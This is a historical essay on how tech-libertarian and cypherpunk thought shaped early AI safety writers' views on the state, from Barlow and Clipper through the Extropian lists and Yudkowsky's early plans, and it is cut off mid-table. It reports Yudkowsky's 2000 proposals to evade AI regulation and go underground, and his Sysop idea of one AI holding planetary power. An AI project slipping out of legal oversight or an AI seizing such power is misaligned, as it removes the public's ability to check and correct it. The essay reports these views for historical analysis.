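# Tech libertarianism and the AI safety community's views on the state, from the 1990s to 2026

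## Tech libertarianism and the AI safety community: the background

Tech libertarianism is the view, common in early internet culture, that technology and voluntary exchange order society better than the state. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, writers, funders and organisations concerned that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. It includes the rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong; many effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good; and safety staff at AI companies. The community grew partly out of 1990s internet circles that distrusted government, and its members argued against regulating AI in their first writings on policy. By 2026 many members were asking governments for licensing, audits, treaties and controls on chips, though they still disagreed about whether a state should own the technology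 or develop it with its armed forces.

Concern about AI safety does not by itself imply a view of the state. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, including through engineering, company procedures and public standards. It uses "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of keeping the aims and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values. A researcher can think alignment is urgent and still think a government ministry is the wrong body to handle it.

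The main link between the two groups was the Extropians, a movement of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits) that began in California in the late 1980s. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on its strongly libertarian mailing list, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to hasten the arrival of AI able to improve itself. His views changed, and the institute turned to the dangers of such AI and how to make it safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Extropians were part of a wider internet culture whose members were already at odds with government.

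### Barlow and the cypherpunks

John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote the best-known statement of that quarrel. On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that set penalties for indecent material on the internet. Barlow (1996) replied from Davos the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty over life online.

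Barlow argued first that the network's users had never consented to government rule over it. He also argued that lawmakers did not understand the network, whose "unwritten codes" already kept better order than statutes would. Nor, he said, could they enforce their laws there, since online identities have no bodies to coerce and anyone can copy an idea at no cost. He expected users to develop a social contract in place of law, with the Golden Rule as the one principle they would all recognise. He conceded that people online would go on consenting to government "rule over our bodies". He wanted an exemption for thought and speech, so by his own reasoning it would not cover a technology able to kill people. In 1997 the Supreme Court, a branch of the government he had renounced, struck down the indecency rules.

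Barlow asserted a right, while the cypherpunks, a network of programmers who organised by mailing list, planned to protect privacy with software. Eric Hughes founded the group with John Gilmore and Tim May, according to a biographical note at Elon University, which describes a mix of cryptographers, privacy advocates and "digital anarchists". In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993), Hughes argued that an open society needs privacy and that neither governments nor corporations will grant it out of kindness, so people who want it must build it with encryption, anonymous mail, digital signatures and electronic money. The cypherpunks would write the software and give it away worldwide, whether or not anyone approved. Hughes reasoned that no one can destroy a published program or shut down a widely dispersed system, and that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's border.

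### The encryption fight

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it. For much of the twentieth century, militaries and intelligence agencies had nearly all the good methods. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a scheme called public key cryptography, which uses one key to lock a message and a different key to unlock it. This lets two strangers write to each other privately without first meeting to share a secret. Philip Zimmermann used the idea in Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email and files that he released publicly in 1991.

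*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts what followed, with open sympathy for the campaigners. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret. The chip attached data to each call that officials could use to obtain the key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of every key and release the halves to police who had legal authority. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a "voluntary program", but officials planned to buy so many of the devices that the rest of the market would follow.

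Only two of the 320 public comments that the government's standards institute received on the plan were favourable. Cypherpunks planned boycotts of AT&T, which had agreed to put the chip in a telephone, and one electronic petition drew more than 50,000 signatures. In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could bypass the access field and keep the encryption. The administration then tried to persuade companies to hold the keys themselves, through government-certified agents, but that plan had also failed by the end of the decade.

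Older export rules, in force at the same time as Clipper, treated encryption software as a munition. In the mid-1990s American firms could seldom get permission to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department about exporting a cryptography textbook and a disk with the same source code. The department let the book go freely but put the disk under arms controls. Investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years because PGP had reached foreign users, then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued with the EFF's support, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In September 1999 the White House lifted virtually all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products.

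*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, draws on interviews with eleven people involved in the key escrow debate, including former officials, lobbyists and activists. Most of them said escrow ended because of industry opposition. Microsoft and its allies argued that foreign customers would never buy American products to which the US government held the keys, and the administration had little answer once the OECD and the European Commission had declined to back escrow in 1997. These accounts differ from the lesson that seemed plain to programmers who had followed the events, which was that the law would give way if they published the software. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had publicly defended Clipper, said that PGP had "no impact at all". Mitch Kapor, an EFF co-founder who had opposed Clipper, recalled PGP as a program that only a technical expert could use.

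Eleven people's recollections after a quarter of a century are not conclusive, especially since some of them have reputations to protect, and one NSA official did credit the court rulings and the public outcry over privacy. But Denning and Kapor had no common interest in belittling PGP. Code seems to have mattered indirectly. A software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, against 133 American ones, and without those products on sale abroad, American firms could not have argued that export controls merely handed business to competitors. As code spread, the policy cost these firms more, and their lobbyists pressed the issue in Washington.

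### The critics

The culture had critics from the start. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) described a West Coast ideology that combined the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies with the ambition of the entrepreneur through a belief that technology would bring freedom by itself. Believers could expect the same machines to create both an "electronic agora", where citizens would debate without censors, and an electronic marketplace without regulators. Barbrook and Cameron also called the Extropians a "cult" whose post-human philosophy European artists and academics were copying.

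Their main objection was historical. For its first twenty years the internet depended almost entirely on the American federal government, and IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. This history is a strong objection to the view that free markets made the internet, but a much weaker one to the view that the state paid for the network and should now leave it alone.

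Venturelli (2001), in *Inventing E-Regulation in the US, EU and East Asia*, later distinguished the agora and the marketplace as two American traditions. Under her "libertarian" model, networks should be open and owned by nobody, with rules that grow out of agreement among users. Under her "liberal market" model, property and contract rights should be strong, and a dominant firm is a sign of success. Supporters of both models resist regulators, but they disagree about private monopolies.

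Langdon Winner, an American philosopher of technology, called this outlook cyberlibertarianism and asked who would hold power under it. In a passage that Fernhout (2010) reposted as *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, Winner complained that its rhetoric was "foggy" about who would gain, who would lose and who would get to decide. *That Deep Romantic Chasm* uses the careers of the writers Stewart Brand and Theodor Nelson to trace the appeal of markets in computing circles to culture as well as economics, which implies that people could pick up the politics along with the style.

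In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) try to connect this history with AI safety. They trace the Californian Ideology into a group of movements that includes transhumanists, Extropians, rationalists and effective altruists, and they treat the group's ideas as the outlook of the technology industry's rulers. They are openly hostile to that outlook. Their genealogy is partly right, but it groups people by their beliefs about the far future, which do not determine their views on government. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare a 2025 text from MIRI, which called for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, with a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which counted regulation among the enemies of progress. Two texts are a small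 sample, but they are enough to show that the group no longer shares a single view of the state.

### Four arguments against state action

Four arguments from economics and the encryption fight recur in debates about AI. The knowledge argument is that officials cannot know enough about a technology to write useful rules for it. It comes from Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the facts a central planner would need are scattered among millions of people, much of it as know-how about particular times and places that no one could write down and send to an office. Hayek was arguing against central planning, and he accepted general rules such as bans on certain poisons. Technologists extend his argument to general rules, usually on the ground that their field changes faster than law can. The Clipper chip is the standard example. The NSA knew a great deal about ciphers, and a panel of outside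 experts had praised the chip's cipher, yet a single researcher found a flaw in the system around it. Kehl and colleagues report the conclusion that such a government was not fit to dictate technical standards. It is also possible that the problem was secrecy and that open review would have caught the flaw.

The capture argument, that politicians and incumbent firms will bend rules to their own ends, comes from public choice economics, which assumes that officials and voters pursue their own interests just as buyers and sellers do. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Barlow accused "obsolete information industries" of proposing laws to perpetuate themselves. The theory also applies to firms that lobby against rules, as Microsoft did, so the absence of a regulation may result from capture too.

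The enforcement argument, which came from Hughes, is that bans fail and push the work to secret, foreign or reckless developers. Zimmermann told Congress in 1996 that stopping encryption was like trying to "legislate the tides and the weather". That year the National Research Council, which advises the American government, reported that people would have many technical ways round a ban on unescrowed encryption. A presidential advisory committee found in 1998 that export controls had helped German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms build their own skills. The argument is strongest for technology that people can copy for free and develop without special equipment. It is weaker for technology that depends on scarce hardware, and the largest AI models need a great many specialised chips.

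The concentration argument is that giving a state control of a powerful technology is itself a grave danger. Jarvis and Martin quote the version that Zimmermann gave the Senate in 1996. He said that democracies sometimes elect very bad people and normally remove them, but that a government able to watch every move its opponents made might be "the last government we ever elect". His argument didn't depend on the officials of 1996 being wicked, only on the means of surveillance outlasting them. On this argument, a competent state is more worrying than a clumsy one. That puts it in some tension with the knowledge argument, though the same people often use both.

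### Regulation, nationalization and partnership

In these disputes, "the state" can mean regulation, nationalization or partnership. Under regulation, private developers keep their technology and the government sets rules for it, such as requiring a license before a developer trains or releases certain models. Nationalization is government ownership or direct control of AI development, whether through law, contract or emergency powers. In a partnership, the government and a company cooperate by agreement, through purchases, funding or shared information, and the company stays in charge of its own affairs, though a large enough contract can blur the line between partnership and government control.

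Regulation, partnership and nationalization all had rough counterparts in the encryption fight. Export licences were a form of regulation. Clipper was mostly a partnership, since government engineers designed the chip, AT&T agreed to install it in its devices, and the government promised to buy them. The closest thing to nationalization was the military and intelligence services' earlier near-monopoly on good ciphers.

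A person may favour one kind of state involvement and oppose another. The National Research Council opposed any ban on encryption inside the United States but wanted to keep some export controls. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, lobbied hard against key escrow, yet in 1996 his firm joined an alliance to develop a version of it in return for easier exports. The four arguments also apply more strongly to some kinds of involvement than to others. Fear of concentrated power counts most against nationalization and little against an audit rule. In a partnership, officials learn from the firms, which eases the knowledge problem but also makes capture more likely.

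### How to tell influence from coincidence

If a cypherpunk in 1993 and an AI researcher in 2005 both say that bans are futile, the researcher may have learned this from the cypherpunk or worked it out independently. People who were active in both groups are the strongest evidence of a link between them. Gilmore, for instance, helped found the cypherpunks and also spoke for Barlow's EFF. But people who associate with a group don't always share its views. Denning had defended hacker culture in print before she defended the Clipper chip.

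Shared wording is good evidence of influence when the phrase is distinctive and the supposed source came first. Andreessen's description of markets as "a discovery machine", which Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, closely resembles the title of a 1968 lecture by Hayek, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure". Credit is a poor guide, since Barlow invited readers to pass his text on without his name. A shared argument, with no common people or phrases behind it, is the weakest evidence. Senator Patrick Leahy did not need a mailing list to doubt, as he did in 1994, that any sophisticated criminal would use a code to which the government had the keys.

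Hostility to regulation could also have explanations other than libertarianism. Some early writers on AI risk expected a fast takeoff, in which an AI able to improve itself would quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A legislature would be too slow to respond, so a convinced social democrat who expected this could reach the same conclusion as a libertarian. Another possible explanation is lack of political access, since a small group that no official will listen to has every reason to put its effort elsewhere. A writer who was hostile to regulation because of a forecast should change position when the forecast changes, and one who lacked access should do so when officials start to listen, while a committed libertarian should stay opposed in both cases.

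Commercial interest is harder to separate from other motives, because firms seldom argue from profit in public. The best evidence of a company's motives is its support for a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals, or its opposition to one that would have helped it. Interest can also work indirectly. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel during the Clipper dispute, told Jarvis and Martin that technology companies had long supported civil liberties groups for their own business reasons. The activists could be sincere and still owe much of their reach to corporate money.

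## Extropian mailing lists and nanotechnology safety, 1988–2000

Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Bell, later a law professor, started the Extropian movement by launching the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute two years later, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. The Extropians' mailing list started in about August 1991 and overlapped with the cypherpunks. In November 1993, a reader named Greg Downing wrote that everyone on the list seemed to oppose government intervention and asked what Extropians should do about it. Tim May (1993), in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, answered that some people on the list expected strong cryptography to make the state's power decline, perhaps even collapse fairly suddenly.

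### Spontaneous order and the revision of 1998

A spontaneous order is a pattern, such as a language or a set of market prices, that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone designing it. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that because transhumanists sought powerful technologies that would change society enormously, they had a duty to consider constraints on how they pursued their goals. He proposed respect for spontaneous order as one such constraint, so libertarian economics entered Extropian doctrine partly as a safety rule.

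By January 1996 spontaneous order was one of five official Extropian principles, alongside Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism and Intelligent Technology. More (1996) wrote in *The Extropian Principles* that society was evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism and democracy towards a system in which autonomous agents shared power and a market coordinated their plans. He argued, in nearly Hayek's terms, that no group of experts could understand and control an economy, and that prices carried more information than any person or organisation could gather. He had also suggested privatising the air when the Ottawa Citizen (1995) asked him about pollution. The first ten books he recommended included David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which makes the case for a society without a state, and Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the founding text of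 molecular nanotechnology.

In August 1996 a long-standing member told More that an early version of the Extropian principles had "Cooperative Diversity" in place of Spontaneous Order (More, 1996, *Re: The Extropian Principles*). More was already planning to replace Spontaneous Order, at that time with "Self-Ownership". In *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) explained that he still thought markets were usually the best way to organise things, but no longer wanted to make them an essential part of the creed. He would accept even an economy without money if someone could make it work and it left people free to experiment. Ten days later he announced that "Open Society" had replaced Spontaneous Order.

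The 1998 version dropped the principle, along with any duty to favour markets, but kept much of the suspicion of the state. In *The Extropian Principles*, now at version 3.0 with seven principles, More (1998) repeated the passage on experts, adding only the word "coercive" before "central control". He added opposition to "dangerous concentrations of coercive power", a general form of the concentration argument. But he also endorsed the rule of law, called government a means to happiness and progress, and accepted bureaucratic institutions as long as their members could leave.

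Some longtime members disliked this. In August 1999 a chip designer who posted as Mark wrote that he had joined when the list had "an explicit anarcho-capitalist bias" and considered the changes "a wimp-out". Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Transhuman List Blatant Commentary*, replied that anyone who wanted to survive the coming technologies had to balance freedom against the risks of very open societies. Another member, in *Re: Liberty vs. Extropy*, said that apart from lower taxes he already had all the freedom he could use.

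### Members who later wrote on AI or digital money

Six people from this circle reappear in the history of AI risk or digital money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's part is the easiest to establish because many of his messages survive. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about betting markets for *Extropy*. His university web page still carries a 1995 Observer article that named Ayn Rand and Hayek among the movement's influences. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has acknowledged posting to the list in the mid-1990s.

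Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai worked on money that no government would issue. Finney wrote about electronic cash for *Extropy* and in 2009 received the first bitcoin payment. He is very probably the "Hal" who recalled in 1996 that he had joined the list in August 1991. Szabo wrote for the magazine about "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, and later designed a forerunner of bitcoin. Dai published another forerunner, b-money, in 1998, and later wrote about AI risk. His web domain hosts an archive of the Extropians' messages. List members were divided over nanotechnology, the most dangerous technology they could then imagine.

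### The thread of 1 September 1999

That technology was molecular nanotechnology. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the idea, from Drexler's 1986 book, of tiny mobile "assemblers" that would bond atoms into chosen patterns and could build almost anything physically possible. Nobody had made one, but Extropians hoped assemblers would make goods cheap and abundant. They also feared weapons, or machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed everything.

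Evans (1999), in *Re: Fears of Nanotech*, accepted that governments might abuse nanotechnology but was more afraid of individuals, because there are so many of them. He pointed out that some governments had been able to destroy the world for years and had not done it. He doubted that the usual proposal for defence, a network of protective machines called an active shield, could be made reliable, since a single serious bug might kill everyone. If governments banned the sale or development of assemblers, he "wouldn't rail against it". He thought a ban might well work, because development took a lot of money and organisation, and that regulation would only get harder with delay.

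Evans used none of the four arguments against state action. He gave the concentration argument some weight but set it aside because of the historical record, and he denied the factual premise of the enforcement argument.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied within two hours in *Principle of Nonsuppression*. He set Evans's question beside a passage from the "Transtopian" principles, in which the list member den Otter called for AI research to be monitored and "curbed if necessary". Yudkowsky predicted that futurists who feared different technologies would wear each other out with sabotage. He also made the enforcement argument, that a ban would give nanotechnology to Iraq instead of the United States, or drive an AI project into secrecy, where the public could not supervise it or correct its errors. He suggested that Singularitarians, people working to create greater-than-human intelligence, might adopt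 "Nonsuppression" as a principle, or at least a rule against being the first to suppress.

He then predicted that anyone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would end up with a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". This is closest to the capture argument, since politicians would extend a rule well beyond what its sponsors intended. But he expected panic to drive them, rather than an incumbent firm. The message ended with his usual signature, which included "Voting for Libertarians".

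The signature shows his politics more clearly than his reasoning. He said he was "still running the numbers" and did not trust his own idealism. He also warned that if the Transtopians got AI regulated, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology. That threat suggests he did not oppose all such laws on principle. In its first form, Nonsuppression was largely a truce between technologists who feared one another's projects.

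Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that curbing a technology "by no means has to involve government-imposed bans". He thought that the American military would ignore a civilian ban and that people could break, twist or evade any law. He too used the enforcement argument, but he used it to oppose relying on bans rather than to oppose restraint. He called suppressing nuclear proliferation a great idea and said that big governments, stupid as they might be, offered fairly good stability.

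He also doubted that any ban would pass, because too much money was at stake. Yudkowsky sarcastically cited strong encryption, whose export the government restricted despite the money at stake. But later that month the White House, under pressure from industry, announced that it would lift most of those restrictions, which weakened Yudkowsky's example.

Yudkowsky refined his position in response to the nuclear case. He now opposed suppressing the creation of a dangerous technology but was "fully in favor" of suppressing its spread. He wanted Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, to conquer the world as soon as it had assemblers, so that nobody else could get them. He added that the United States should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

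Den Otter replied the next day that he would not trust the United States with absolute power, because without checks it would probably become "a very nasty dictatorship". He added that America's lead over the Soviet Union had been too small for conquest anyway. Instead of a ban, he proposed persuading individual scientists to abandon dangerous work, and hinted half-jokingly at "more drastic measures" for those who refused.

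Mark, the chip designer, said that such "control freaks" scared him more than anything else about the future. Yudkowsky replied that ordinary violence has a stable libertarian solution, in which everyone keeps the capacity for force and people gang up on anyone who starts using it. With nanotechnology, he argued, the first attacker might wipe out all the others, so whoever got it first had a responsibility to stop its spread "by any means necessary". He really wanted AI, which he thought would make both nanotechnology and global surveillance unnecessary. Mark objected that software lagged far behind hardware and that no sudden takeover was coming. Both men had libertarian sympathies, but they disagreed about world conquest because they had different forecasts of the pace of technology.

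The strength of the enforcement argument also depended on facts of this kind. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, pointed out that uranium mining and rockets are large, expensive and easy to observe, while biotechnology and nanotechnology can work at very small scales. Evans had assumed the opposite about cost, and neither could settle the question because no assembler existed.

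### Self-regulation at the Foresight Institute

Den Otter had struggled to name a good form of restraint that did not involve the state. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology, was already working on one. In February 1999 it held a workshop in Monterey, California. The institute lists among the participants Drexler, the leading Extropian Greg Burch, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, and Ralph Merkle, who had helped invent public key cryptography. The first public version of their guidelines appeared on 14 June 2000, according to the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

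The people developing the technology were to write their own rules, based on current knowledge, and revise them as the field advanced. The Foresight Institute contrasted this with "reflexive, or poorly informed controls" that outsiders might impose, which is a version of the knowledge argument. It left open whether the state would need to add further controls, which would depend partly on how well the voluntary ones worked.

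Foresight's precedent was the guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. It presented those guidelines as self-regulation by biologists, but the National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, issued them, and laboratories had to follow them to get its funding. Nanotechnology had no equivalent funder that could make every developer comply, and a voluntary code would do little about the hostile individuals whom Evans feared.

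The lawyer Martine Rothblatt made a different criticism of the guidelines. They recommended both minimal regulation and rules fitted to each specific risk, but in her experience rulebooks get longer as they get more specific. The guidelines also included criminal sanctions for misuse, which only a state can impose. According to the Foresight Institute, a later version consisted of scorecards that developers would use to assess themselves.

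### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Two months before Foresight published, Bill Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had called for something much stronger. In *Wired*, he described his alarm on reading a preprint by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that humans would gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. Joy was most troubled by a passage about a future in which intelligent machines do everything better than people can. He argued for relinquishment, a decision by society not to develop a dangerous technology at all. He applied it to the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, where he thought self-replication made accidents and abuses far harder to contain.

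It is less clear how much state power Joy wanted. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) describes him as believing that people must not develop any such technology, and groups him with two writers who wanted a moratorium. But in a talk later in 2000, Joy said some people had misread him as demanding a ban. The Foresight Institute carried a report of his remarks on its news site under a headline about common sense.

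Foresight stated in its guidelines that the need for some controls should not prevent responsible development. This position predated Joy's call for relinquishment, since the workshop took place more than a year before his article. Max More replied to Joy for the Extropians in the essay *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. Yudkowsky made the fullest case against suppression from these circles.

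In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he expanded and revised until April 2001, Yudkowsky (2000) turned the suggestion of 1999 into a finished principle. He repeated the enforcement argument that trying to ban nanotechnology in the Western democracies would only move its development to rogue states or terrorists. He also repeated his prediction about a comprehensive bill and compared lobbying for a narrow one to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He again warned of mutual sabotage, describing it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking the other but both do better if neither does. He added an ethical reason, which applied the knowledge argument to himself instead of to officials. He could not presume to know better than the people developing a "dangerous" technology, and for all he knew AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

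He openly acknowledged the principle's libertarian origins, writing that Singularitarianism "grew out of transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which had grown out of libertarian science fiction. Even the wording of the rule, non-initiation of suppression, followed the anarcho-capitalist rule against initiating force. His acknowledgment is better evidence of influence than a shared mailing list, but he immediately added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument".

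His forecast alone would have favored a ban on nanotechnology. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short planetwide war and that AI had to arrive first, so an effective ban would have given him the time he needed. He rejected a ban because he thought bans did not work and would spread to AI. Both were empirical claims that his libertarian upbringing on the internet made easy to believe.

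### *The Plan to Singularity*

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had a plan with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that volunteers build open-source AI tools, that an industry grow up around them, and that a new non-profit, the Singularity Institute, fund an AI able to improve itself. He was in a hurry because he estimated that nanotechnology was as likely as not to arrive by about 2010.

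He thought the easiest and safest path required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians" and opponents of technology who were busy worrying about something else. Because these conditions were probably unattainable, he thought supporters should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". He did not expect a complete and enforceable ban in the United States unless AI became a major public issue. He considered limits on government funding and rules requiring public disclosure more likely. Other laws, which he declined to specify, might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China, so he recommended keeping copies of its work in several offshore locations. He saw "some slight chance" that legislators would hold back if they could see that a ban would only send the project overseas.

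He had a cypherpunk contingency plan for a complete ban. The programmers would disperse, become anonymous and submit their code through PGP, the encryption program at the centre of the 1990s disputes. "In short, we may need to go underground", he wrote, though he did not think they needed to be ready to vanish at a moment's notice. He wanted to encourage encryption "whether governments like it or not". He applied similar reasoning to software patents that companies had obtained in bad faith. He argued that these patents had no moral authority and that anonymous developers abroad could write whatever a court forbade, but that the institute should fight in court first.

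The plan's details assumed a role for the state. The institute would seek tax-exempt status, might later need a sister organisation to lobby politicians, and should put its offices where principled police would protect them from violent opponents.

He wanted almost no secrecy inside the institute. It should publish its accounts and even staff salaries, he argued, because secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret". Openness would also let the engineers leave with the code and start again elsewhere if the board interfered. He preferred to wait before involving the general public. If the project could finish without ever becoming a "public policy" issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should". He thought introductory articles should leave out the most startling predictions but contain no lies, and the full account would stay on the web for anyone who looked.

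He was most hostile to politics when it came to who should decide the AI's goals. He called this an engineering question and would not give coercive power over it to the board, a government, a vote of Singularitarians or a "planetary plebiscite". In his experience, power was "something that other people use to screw up your life", and he included himself among those who should not have it. Yet leaving the choice to the engineers would give a handful of people more influence over everyone else than any government ever had. He answered that engineers might make mistakes, but that making the question political would be worse. Commercial interest explains little of this. He expected some supporters to get rich, but he rejected venture capital because investors would want a proprietary product and slow the work down.

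After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note declaring much of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a private research team might build the AI with fewer resources, and the institute no longer planned to develop it as open source. Ten months before the institute opened, he had objected to banning AI partly because a ban would take the work out of public view.

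## The Singularity Institute's case against regulation, 2000–2014

A year after the Singularity Institute opened, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, explained at near-book length how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while it improved itself. He called this a Friendly AI. Most of the text is about design, but near the end he graded three policies with a plus or minus sign after each name. He gave regulation and relinquishment a minus, and he gave a plus to "selective support", which means picking the technology you like and trying to speed it up.

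The grades rested on Yudkowsky's forecast that computing power would keep growing whatever governments did about AI. Faster computers would make an AI easier to build, because brute force could replace understanding, but would not make it easier to give the AI good goals. Delay would therefore let less and less capable people build an AI they could not make safe, until any good programmer could build one or one arose by accident. With that much computing power available, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". He also still wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. On this forecast, a law that slowed AI research but not chip-making would do harm however well Congress wrote it.

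### Why regulation and relinquishment got a minus

Yudkowsky thought the main factor already favoring safety was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to get Friendliness right. A review board, he argued, would help if even one leading project was less competent than the board, but it would also impose its ideas on all the better projects. He saw no reason to expect a committee to solve the problem of Friendliness when convening one would not solve the problem of AI.

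He was fairly sure a committee would choose something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature. The model was Isaac Asimov's laws, which forbid a robot to harm a human being. He argued that people like such absolutes because they imagine an AI with a human urge to dominate that must be restrained. He thought an AI would have no such urge unless its makers put it there. He feared a mistake in the AI's goals, and his remedy was an AI that wanted to stay Friendly and could correct its programmers' errors. He expected legislators to see that freedom as a loophole and close it. He allowed that Congress might come to understand the theory, but wanted to see this happen before anyone made plans that relied on it.

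He also did not see how a court could check compliance. An inspector could verify that designers had followed the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guideline on encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, but not that programmers had been honest with themselves when they told an AI what was good. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is made of separable parts. A programmer who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could objectively enforce and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge each project for themselves.

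Yudkowsky also thought politics would damage the research. He expected to improve his own theory with time, and making any theory official would, in his view, replace the "fair combat of opinions" with political influence. His ethical objection was that the argument "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" fails as soon as someone else makes it too.

Yudkowsky considered relinquishment close to impossible. Joy had written that "we" must give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that a humanity united enough to do that could more easily end world hunger. Even if the United States and most other countries adopted a policy against AI, he argued, computers would go on improving, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had not complied, then of factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted people to get rid of nuclear weapons as a test case before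 they claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing. He also thought a failed ban would do harm. It would drive AI projects into secrecy, as he had warned in 1999, stop researchers from spreading the theory of Friendliness, and give the lead to people who were less likely to have heard of it. He accepted that a backlash might keep human cloning rare, but thought a single success anywhere would be enough to defeat a ban on AI.

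Selective support could start to work before its supporters had any political power. Yudkowsky advised interested readers to work on Friendly AI themselves or to support the Singularity Institute. This advice suited a charity that relied on donations, but it was also about the only strategy open to a small group that no official was consulting. It is therefore weak evidence of either self-interest or ideology.

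Most of this combines the knowledge argument, applied to a subject Yudkowsky thought almost nobody understood, with the enforcement argument against bans. The concentration argument is missing. Yudkowsky thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become a "Sysop", a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and he treated "No one entity can be trusted with power" as a factual claim that might turn out to be false. The Sysop would keep a libertarian order. It would stop people from coercing each other and otherwise leave them alone, and it might offer everyone alive a six-billionth share of the Solar System, with property rights. Yudkowsky kept the libertarian ideal of individual choice, but he was willing to let a good machine protect it with more power than any state has had.

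### The debate with Bill Hibbard

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book on superintelligent machines, sent *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003. He called the institute's neglect of politics "a fundamental error" (Hibbard, 2003). He expected the singularity, the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people, to upset every existing relation of power. He wrote that the dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on researchers' $5,000 computers, and that these owners would give them goals such as profit or military strength. Researchers' good intentions would not help much, because rich organisations would hire the researchers, buy their ideas or read their work. Governments might seize the research, as he said they had done with cryptography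 in the 1970s. He thought only a strong public movement, backed by an agency with power to monitor AI projects, could make these organisations protect everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied within a day. Hibbard had warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals, and Yudkowsky extended the warning to "the good intentions and competence of governments". He said that few people wanted to destroy the world, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He also denied that there was a conflict of interest. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that represented the whole species. Without that knowledge, people would lose control of the AI whatever they told it to want, so they would only be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

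He then listed six assumptions that he believed lay behind Hibbard's politics. Hibbard answered each of them on 11 May.

| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding the long-term effects of what one does. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on algorithms too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones. |
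| No AI will improve itself rapidly or be decisively first. AIs will enter society gradually and improve at about the same rate. | He asked where this came from, since his book discusses how AIs should be trained and how they will evolve. |
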